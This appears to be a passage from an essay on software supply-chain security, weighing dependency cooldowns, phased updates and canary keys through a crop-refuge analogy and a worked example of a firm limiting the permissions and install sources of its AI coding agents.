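A farmer who plants a refuge usually owns the protected fields beside it, knows which plants are at risk and stands to lose only part of a harvest. Nearby Bt plants may reduce the loss. *The Halo Effect* explains that moths from ordinary plants lay some of their eggs on Bt plants, where the larvae die. By contrast, someone who installs a software package early often doesn't know that others rely on them, and may lose every password on the machine.

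Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, doesn't want his safety to "depend on someone else getting hacked first". But someone who gives up a defence out of fairness becomes one more possible victim and may give others very little extra warning. A hospital that installed releases early for the sake of strangers would put its own patients at risk.

One compromise is for users to take turns installing updates first. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, offers each update to a random 10% of computers, then adds another 10% every six hours unless it detects a fault (*Phased updates*). The selection changes with each update, so the same people don't always go first. Ubuntu designed this to catch accidental faults, which show up in crash reports, so it may miss malware that quietly copies passwords without causing a crash.

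The phased releases that quad proposes for packages would make each project wait 14 × √*h* days, where *h* is effectively a random number between 0 and 1. This favours late installation, not early installation as quad says. The share of projects that have installed a release by day *t* is (*t* / 14)², which is 0.5% after one day and 25% after a week. Half would wait about ten days or more. The formula would therefore limit early warnings as well as early victims.

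Leaving people exposed is easiest to justify when they have agreed to it, their losses are small and nothing else could serve the same purpose. Leaving some crops unprotected may meet the last condition, since only living insects can dilute resistance. Exposing people to new software packages mostly doesn't, because a test machine can install a release as well as a hobbyist can.

### Whether to recommend such a defence in public

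Publicly recommending a defence increases the share of people who use it, which can eliminate the protection it provides. Paterson accepts that individuals choose to wait before installing new releases, but objects to making this an industry standard. ActiveState's *Beyond dependency cooldowns* predicts that attackers will routinely delay their malware once cooldowns are widespread.

Keeping a defence quiet also harms people. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) argues that waiting a week brings a surprisingly large benefit for very little effort. If advisers told only their clients about it, the people with the least expert help would stay exposed the longest, and attackers would probably find out anyway. ActiveState and Semgrep both sell security products, so neither is neutral.

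Whether to recommend a defence should depend on how much of its value remains once everyone uses it. If a useful part remains, as it does for cooldowns when scanning is good, advisers should recommend the defence openly, explain what it relies on and say when they will review the advice. If universal use would return everyone to their original risk, a standards body shouldn't require it. An adviser may still suggest it to an individual client, but should make clear that the benefit is temporary and may leave others worse off.

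### A firm whose coding agents install packages

Suppose a software firm uses AI agents that write code, install packages and hold keys to its repositories and cloud accounts. It plans to add a seven-day cooldown and some canary keys.

The cooldown relies on other people finding malware within the week, and the canaries rely on thieves not recognising them. Narrow permissions depend on neither, so the firm starts with them. An agent that edits the public website gets no access to customer records. Schneider mentions malware that tried to explore a victim's machine using the AI tools already on it, so the firm has to limit what its agents can do as well as which keys they hold.

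The firm must also make sure the cooldown applies to its coding agents. ActiveState says that these agents now add most of the new packages in many projects, often from sources the company hasn't approved. An agent that runs an install command outside a project can miss that project's settings. Seth Larson, who prompted Nesbitt to survey cooldowns, wants every installer to accept one setting for the whole machine. The firm goes further by blocking the public registries and making agents install from its own mirror, a local copy that holds back each release until it is seven days old.

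Some releases are too urgent to delay for a week. According to Datadog Security Labs, a 12-hour delay would have stopped both the Axios malware and an earlier attack called s1ngularity. The firm therefore sets 12 hours as the minimum delay for urgent features, and lets an employee approve a security fix sooner after checking that it is genuine.

To estimate its risk at full adoption, the firm assumes that its agents would choose four malicious releases a year and that only scanners look for them. At the detection rate used earlier for active malware, 3% of these releases go undetected for the week, causing about 0.12 infections a year. If attackers make the malware lie dormant and detection falls to 0.1 a day, 50% go undetected, causing an expected two infections a year. The firm checks these guesses by having testers put harmless dormant packages into the mirror, and by giving the testers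 the latest programs for recognising canaries.

The firm replaces the missing early installers with a machine that installs each new release as soon as it comes out. The machine holds only canary keys, and its clock runs several weeks ahead to trigger malware that is set to activate later. If this catches half of what the scanners miss, expected infections fall from two a year to one. The firm reports what it finds to the registry, so other users get the warnings that early installers used to provide.

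Next, the defender varies what a thief could learn by giving each agent its own keys, which expire after an hour, and by using different kinds of canaries in different places for each project. Expiry will stop someone who sells stolen keys a week later, but not thieves who try them within seconds. Narrow permissions are the main protection against those faster thieves.

Finally, the firm chooses its warning signs. Suppose registries report 40 malicious releases each quarter in the languages it uses. If 3% of them go undetected for longer than a seven-day wait, four or more will do so in only 3% of quarters. If the share rises to 20%, four or more will do so in 97% of quarters, so four is a good warning threshold. The count will lag behind events because it leaves out malware nobody has found yet, so the firm also tests its canaries every month and treats any missed alert as a reason to replace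 them.

The firm schedules a review in six months, or earlier if the main installers turn on cooldowns by default. If they do so before the six months are up, a longer wait may not be the best response. At a detection rate of 0.1 a day, 22% of malicious releases would still be undetected even after 15 days, and the longer wait would delay security fixes that have no advisory. The firm would probably do better to let its agents install fewer packages and have somebody review each new one.
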